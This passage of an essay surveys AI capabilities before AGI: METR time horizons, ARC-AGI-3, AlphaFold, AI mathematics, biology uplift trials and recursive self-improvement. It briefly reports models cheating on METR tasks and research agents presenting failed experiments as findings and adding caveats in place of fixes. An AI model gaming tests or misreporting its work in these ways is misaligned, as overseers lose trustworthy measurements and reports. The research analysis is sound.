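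Drexler answered the argument about speed by accepting that in markets and battles, people gain an advantage by handing control to machines that react faster. But in strategic decisions, he argued, the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they get, so there is less pressure to give up control. He and Branwen could both be right about different kinds of work. Another reply is that most of a modern system's ability comes from training a very large model to predict fixed data, which involves no action, so the agent is a small addition to something more like a tool.

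Events since 2019 fit Branwen's view better than Drexler's. Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model now translates, writes code and gives legal advice. Companies have since given these models tools and let them act. Drexler later accepted that language models make general agents easier to develop than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. But in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he still expects language models to serve mainly as the interface between people and a wide range of specialised systems.

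### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would produce a general intelligence by copying one that already exists. It requires a very detailed scan of a human brain, a model of how each neuron responds to the signals it receives, and enough computing power to run the model. If all three were achieved, the emulation would think much like the person whose brain was scanned.

Brain emulation would change what safety researchers have to do, since they would be dealing with a humanlike mind. It would also raise new policy questions, such as what rights a copy of a person has. Kokotajlo expected emulation to make the arrival of AGI easier to predict, presumably because people can measure how much of a brain they can scan and simulate.

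Scanning has advanced a lot since he wrote. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

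Simulating an animal's behaviour accurately takes more than a map of how its neurons connect. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections decades ago, but as of April 2020, to Kokotajlo's knowledge, nobody understood neurons well enough to simulate the worm's behaviour accurately. The map doesn't show everything about how the neurons respond or how their connections change as the worm learns.

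With that much left to do, emulation is a poor candidate for the first AGI. But the research might still speed up ordinary AI development by improving our understanding of neurons, even if nobody ever scans a whole human brain.

### How long a task can AI finish?

Today's AI systems are broad but uneven, and most attempts to measure their capability use the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve showing how their chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length means the time people need, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a two-hour task.

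The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is more useful to somebody deciding what to delegate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these estimates from METR's data:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
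| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 could do half of the tasks that take a person a day and a half (its 50% horizon), but it could do 80% of tasks only if they took about an hour (its 80% horizon). Gemini 3.1 Pro had about half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but a slightly longer 80% horizon, so the ranking of models can depend on how much reliability the user needs. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of this particular ranking, with the range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon running from 5 to 61 hours.

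A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a system can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A user who learns which tasks the system does reliably can therefore get more out of it than the average suggests.

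METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The people who set the human times had little background knowledge of each task, like new employees, so someone who already knows the project would often be faster. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

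By the spring of 2026, the test also had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also depended on how METR counted cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

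*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing figures from The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

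The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when nobody will know for months whether a research idea was good.

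The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart is misleading even about computer science. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI. Real projects at these companies are messier than test tasks, and AI handles much shorter pieces of them. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Data from real use are also biased, because employees choose what to delegate and may not try the longest tasks. But they still show what AI currently does for a company better than METR's tests do.

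### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. OpenAI had already argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

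Memory seems to explain most of the gap. In the standard set-up, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort. With the memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, including none.

The standard set-up is the same for every company's models, so it is the right one for measuring progress. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard set-up. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that same set-up, which is still a very large improvement. For comparing Astra with people, the 99.9% is arguably fairer, since human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

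Astra also learned efficiently. With the memory features, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, and Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that there isn't yet enough evidence for the label. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, which real life often lacks. Brockman's claim is less direct than the headlines suggested. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model.

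### Does "before AGI" still have an end date?

None of Kokotajlo's three forms describes Astra well, because each assumes one shortcoming that applies to every task. Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, but METR's staff found no use for any of the tests that AI models designed. Astra can also be expensive. Its score of 62.7% cost about $26,000, which would pay people for roughly 2,000 attempts at a game, before bonuses.

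A system this uneven will meet different definitions of AGI at different times, perhaps years apart. Brockman assumes this too, since he expects people to agree on the date only afterwards. The period before AGI is therefore better understood as a gradual transition. Planners learn more by asking which tasks AI can do reliably, at what price and for whom, because a model that can't judge a philosophical argument may still be able to break into a power company's network.

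The transition could still end abruptly. Most jobs need several skills, and an employer can't replace a researcher with a system that writes excellent code but can't judge which experiments are worth running. If judgment is the last skill AI lacks for many jobs, a modest improvement in it could make AI capable of all of them at about the same time.

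## Can AI speed up science before it is general?

An AI system that can only do research in one field can't run an army or a company, but armies and companies can use what it helps people discover. Kokotajlo suggested that narrow research tools might produce several of the other technologies on his list. Suppose a program that predicts the properties of materials helps one country develop a battery that stores twice as much energy for its weight. That country's drones could then fly much further, even though nobody designed the program for drones.

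Defence can benefit in the same way. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers quickly worked out the shape of the protein that the virus uses to enter cells, which helped them design the mRNA vaccines.

A research tool shifts power only if some people can use its results before others can. Google DeepMind released the protein shapes predicted by its AlphaFold program for free, so they gave no country a lead. A government might gain a lead by keeping such a tool secret.

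### How AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have published about 130,000 different structures, which cover less than 0.1% of known proteins.

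A computer cannot test every shape a protein could take. A small protein of 100 amino acids could fold in about 10⁴⁷ ways. At 10¹³ tries per second, testing them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

AlphaFold narrows the search by comparing the sequences of related proteins in many organisms. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together as the proteins evolve, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

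Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested predictions of protein structures every two years against structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Its main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close enough to their true positions. The judges treat a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Until 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, which astonished the other competitors.

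In July 2021, DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 and 365,000 predicted structures. A year later, it had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. For safety reasons, it left out viral proteins.

### What AlphaFold sped up

Hill and Stein found almost no change between 2021 and early 2024 in the number of experimental protein structures researchers published, which suggests that AlphaFold did not replace laboratory work. Many researchers instead used its predictions to make their experiments easier. X-ray measurements of a protein are easier to interpret if you start from a similar shape, and AlphaFold can supply one when nobody has solved the structure of a related protein. By the end of the period, more than half of the X-ray studies of such proteins that reported a starting shape had taken it from AlphaFold.

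AlphaFold also changed which proteins biologists study. Before its release, about 8% of the proteins in a large curated database had an experimental structure. AlphaFold added little to knowledge of those proteins, so Hill and Stein used them as a comparison group. Research on the other proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to this group, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Part of this relative increase may come from biologists switching away from the comparison group rather than from more research overall.

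AlphaFold, for example, helped Andrea Pauli's laboratory work out how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. The laboratory had already shown that the protein was essential for fertilisation. AlphaFold's predictions suggested that it recognises three sperm proteins working together, including one that nobody had linked to reproduction. The team then confirmed the prediction with experiments.

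Hill and Stein found no similar change in early drug research. They counted published experiments that test whether a small molecule binds to a protein, which is one of the first steps in finding a drug. These experiments didn't shift noticeably toward the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had revealed. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished.

Hill and Stein think the more likely reason is that a company needs more than a protein's structure before it tests thousands of molecules on it. It also needs evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, which comes from slow work with cells and animals. Studies linking the newly revealed proteins to disease have increased, so more drug research may follow. Another possible reason is that biologists had already worked out the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine. Hill and Stein doubt this,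 because by one estimate drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) give a more favourable account in *AI in Science*. They found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures. Papers linked to it were also twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, although the researchers saw no such increase. Their institute, the Innovation Growth Lab, did the study with support from Google DeepMind.

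The two studies can both be right, because one compares AlphaFold users with other researchers and the other looks at the whole field. Productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, according to a study that Hill and Stein cite. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for such differences by matching researchers with similar careers, but matching can miss differences in ambition or laboratory equipment. The total for the field, which barely changed, is therefore better evidence of whether AlphaFold sped up experimental work overall.

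Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's owner created in 2021 to design drugs with AI, shows how long the later steps take. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that its drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. He later said he "misspoke" and had meant tests that come before human trials (Quartz, 2026). When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, it was still preparing its first drugs for trials.

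Isomorphic's newer software predicts how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, which is closer to what a drug designer needs. The company claims the software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases, but The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated its results.

### Why a faster step may not mean a faster project

The limit that Branwen described for human supervisors applies to every step that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes part of a project faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

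speed-up = 1 ÷ (share unchanged + share AI speeds up ÷ how many times faster)

Suppose AI makes half of the work ten times faster. The other half still takes as long as before, so the project is only about 1.8 times faster:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

A larger gain requires AI to speed up more of the work:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 10 times faster | AI makes it instant |
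|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. If finding a protein's structure took one year of a twelve-year project, getting it instantly would make the project only 9% faster. AI used for AI research may face fewer delays from other steps, since many of the experiments run on computers.

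The calculation leaves out two other possible gains. First, AI might help researchers choose better projects. If better design raised the share of candidate drugs that survive clinical trials from, say, one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even with no trial any shorter. Second, people can shorten the slow steps if they want the result badly enough. For example, regulators created faster reviews because of the AIDS epidemic, and they approved saquinavir, the first drug of its kind against HIV, about six years after biologists published the structure of the protein it blocks.

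### Mathematics, where a computer can check the result

AI could speed up a much larger share of the work in mathematics than in biology or medicine, because mathematicians don't have to grow cells or recruit patients. Kokotajlo listed theorem provers as a separate kind of tool, but many of the new proofs in 2026 came from general language models, which can write proofs in Lean for a computer to check.

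AI improved very quickly on problems whose answers are already known. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra reached its 97.6% little more than a year later. Between the two scores, the research group Epoch AI corrected the test and cut it from 50 problems to 43. The scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but these changes can explain only a small part of the gain.

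AI does much worse on problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write each solution in Lean. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%.

That result is better than it sounds, because Bloom chose the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each also had to be one whose solution, if a person had found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality, according to Epoch AI.

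OpenAI's own announcements look more impressive. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, presents ten results that an internal version of Astra found on problems open for at least a decade. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, and the files contain no unproved steps, according to Quartz (2026).

But the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Ten solutions in twelve attempts would be much more impressive than ten in a thousand. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this uncertainty by fixing the problems and the budget in advance.

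The budget may also explain some of the difference. OpenAI put the cost of finding its solutions at roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten together, but Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each. If he is right, $300 may have been too little for some of the Erdős problems.

A proof in ordinary prose can contain a gap that only a specialist would notice. When an OpenAI model attempted ten research problems in February, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish whether such answers were correct without expert review. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, which removes that doubt, but people still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Otherwise, the computer may confirm a proof of something else.

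In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many of them came with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), from TNW, reports OpenAI's warning that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, so the 722 papers can't all be counted as established theorems. The release also shows how the bottleneck could move from writing proofs to reading them, if AI writes them faster than specialists can read.

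A proof that passes every check may still add little to what mathematicians understand. If it is too long for anyone to read, they can be confident that the result is true and still need years to extract ideas they can use elsewhere.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that these abilities could speed up medicine and engineering. A theorem is only one input in those fields, just as a protein structure is only one input to developing a drug. Cryptography is a more direct route from mathematics to power, because someone who finds a flaw in a code may be able to exploit it without building anything. One of Astra's ten results concerned lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude had found cryptographic weaknesses in work that used $100,000 of computing.

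### Biology and dangerous knowledge

In biology, the knowledge that helps people make medicines can also help them make weapons. Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. Language models often beat experts on written biology tests, but these tests can't show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the work in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models, with their safety filters turned off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represent the laboratory side of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which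 group each person was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. It may have helped with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, although chance could explain that gap. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

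So few people in either group finished that the trial could not rule out a modest effect. The researchers had expected about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The models of mid-2025 are therefore unlikely to give beginners a very large uplift.

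The participants' experience suggests why good test scores didn't carry over. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing the right materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

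Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it judged that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model hadn't reached Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. AI companies set such thresholds to mark levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection.

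This doesn't contradict the trial, because Mythos 5 came out about a year after most of the models the beginners used, and Anthropic was describing a different kind of user. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, spot a wrong answer and act on a correct one, so the same model may help an expert team much more than it helps a beginner. But Anthropic's finding is a company's judgment about its own product, and a randomised trial is stronger evidence about the people and models it covers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

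If experts do gain more than beginners, AI in this field would first strengthen states and organised groups that already have laboratories. The danger from lone amateurs would grow later, as models became better at guiding people through practical work.

The bottlenecks also differ between attack and defence. As Yudkowsky pointed out, designing a vaccine faster doesn't shorten its trials or get it to millions of people. Attackers don't need to prove that anything is safe, though they still need equipment, materials and practical skill. If both sides have equally good research tools, attackers could therefore benefit sooner, unless governments prepare to test and manufacture vaccines much faster than they do now.

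## Could AI research be automated before AGI exists?

An AI system that does AI research could by itself end the period before AGI. Its research would produce more capable AI, which would do more research. If this loop ran fast enough, AGI could arrive before persuasion tools, new weapons or better forecasts had time to change much. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would also come too late if the systems it covers appeared within two years.

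The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no people. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that this process could still fizzle out if new ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something AI can't supply.

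### From code completion to automated research

Code completion mostly saves typing by suggesting the rest of a line that a programmer has started. An automated coder does all the programming an AI project needs. A researcher describes an experiment, and the system writes the code, runs it and fixes whatever breaks. An automated researcher also chooses which questions to study, designs the experiments and interprets the results.

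Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar progression at the company: chatbots that supplied short pieces of code starting in 2023, agents that edited whole files starting in 2025, and current agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. It gives the date of the last stage, when models could build and train their successors, as "20XX?".

Automated coders and AI researchers don't have to be competent at all human tasks, such as comforting a patient or running a hotel. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, much of AI research consists of making complex software more efficient and designing training experiments, and a great deal of that is ordinary software engineering. An automated coder could therefore arrive long before AGI. An automated researcher is closer to AGI, because choosing a good question takes the kind of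 judgment that METR found lacking when it asked models to design new tests.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. The research can still speed up, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the one before.

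Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work. Twice the workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long. Starting from a first doubling that takes a year, the loop runs like this:

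| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 192 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All five | 31 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

If r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That's impossible, so something the formula leaves out, such as a limit on software efficiency, would have to stop the acceleration before then.

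Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop of AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. They base this on estimates of how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. Their result isn't independent support for the earlier paper because it relies heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

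Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, on the boundary, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while AI companies' research staff and computing power have also roughly tripled. Both numbers are uncertain. Other estimates they cite for the yearly improvement in algorithms range from 1.5 times, for small models, to 10 times, for the whole process of making a model. If research inputs tripled in every case, r could be between 0.4 and 2.1.

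### Why chips could slow the loop

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, more AI researchers would have to share them.

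Suppose that, because of this shortage, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research output by only 1.4 times. If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency also takes 1.4 times as much work, so it takes as long as the last one. Progress is then steady, whereas without the shortage it would accelerate into an explosion.

Eth and Davidson consider two such limits: experiments can need a lot of computing power, and training a new system from scratch takes months. They think AI could get around both. Better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips could run more experiments each year and finish each training run sooner.

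This works only if small experiments remain informative. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that progress so far has come largely from such improvements. An automated researcher that found one would have to wait for more chips before anyone could benefit from it. An attempt to measure how well extra researchers can compensate for a lack of computing power was inconclusive.

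Adding researchers also can't always speed up work that has to happen in order. If each experiment depends on the result of the last one, a million copies of an AI researcher will spend most of their time waiting. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over the research.

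### What AI companies report about themselves

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on software projects they already knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The tools had improved a lot by then, but the trial is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

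Most figures from inside AI companies can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic concedes the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More code also requires more checking, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck.

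Anthropic's estimates of AI's overall effect are much smaller than its figures for code. In a survey, its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. Both could be true, because if AI made half of the work four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would be only 1.6 times as fast.

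Outsiders have little to check these claims against. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises an earlier Anthropic report for relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of their research AI companies have automated, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

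OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace. The total also includes hours that agents spend on mistakes, so it is not equivalent to three extra employees for each researcher.

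The same data show how much the agents depended on people. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

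OpenAI went further when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, alongside its *GPT-6.2 System Card*. Astra is the first publicly released model that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules defined that level as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That is close to an automated coder, and the rating is again the company's own assessment.

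### Tests by outsiders

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could run a whole research project. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. For each original paper, one of the researchers who wrote it then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

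The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented the failures as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

The researchers had also told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents needed to redesign their experiments in response, but they added caveats instead. They stopped after spending less than half of their model budget, and one finished seven hours early, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

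Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and also helped write the study. But anonymous conference review has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that repeating the review would reject about half the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, though stronger models have come out since.

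Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested more recent models on a narrower task. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Matching a published success is a demanding standard, since most human researchers who try to invent a new method wouldn't meet it either.

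Anthropic's own evidence on judgment is more favourable. When it compared decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Making one good decision in a project that people have already set up may be much easier than keeping a project on course for a week, which would explain why the agents in the NeurIPS test did so badly.

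Progress is faster where a computer can score the result. For example, AI systems have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and sometimes get better at producing further changes. The studies don't yet show improvement that reliably accelerates.

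### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used the available numbers to roughly test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, that gain has to roughly double research output to keep the loop going, so each point has to add about 15%.

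The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. Even if Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues think very unlikely, each point added only about 9% to the engineers' productivity. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency would raise research output by about half, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

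The answer changes if algorithms are improving tenfold a year, the highest of the estimates. In that case r is 2.1 and the next doubling of software efficiency takes only 1.4 times as much work as the last, so a rise in research output of about half would be enough for the loop to accelerate. But if AI has less than doubled the pace of research, as Anthropic believed in August, doubling software efficiency would multiply research output by at most about 1.2, which is too little even with the higher r.

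So the loop probably isn't sustaining itself yet, but these figures are averages over more than a year, and the effect of each point has been growing. According to OpenAI, the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. Companies don't usually expand their use of a tool that much if it barely helps. AI progress can also speed up without a self-sustaining loop, because better models bring in money for more chips and researchers.

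Even a self-sustaining loop might run for only a short time. Suppose the code that controls a chip's arithmetic already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed. AI could at most double that speed, however many copies work on it. Progress would surge and then slow until AI learned to improve some other part of the process.

The acceleration might also be narrow. Automated researchers could become extremely good at tasks a computer can score, and so speed up work on software and mathematics, while AI's political judgment or its understanding of patients improved no faster than before. In that case, automated research wouldn't end the period before AGI, and other capabilities would still have time to matter. Those that are easy to test, such as finding security holes in software, would improve much sooner than those that depend on slow or ambiguous feedback from people.

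## Could persuasion tools shift power before AGI?

Developers can get some feedback on persuasion quickly. After a chatbot argues with someone about immigration, a survey can show within minutes whether that person's opinion has changed. Developers can then train a model on the result, much as they train models to write code. Finding out whether the change lasts takes months.

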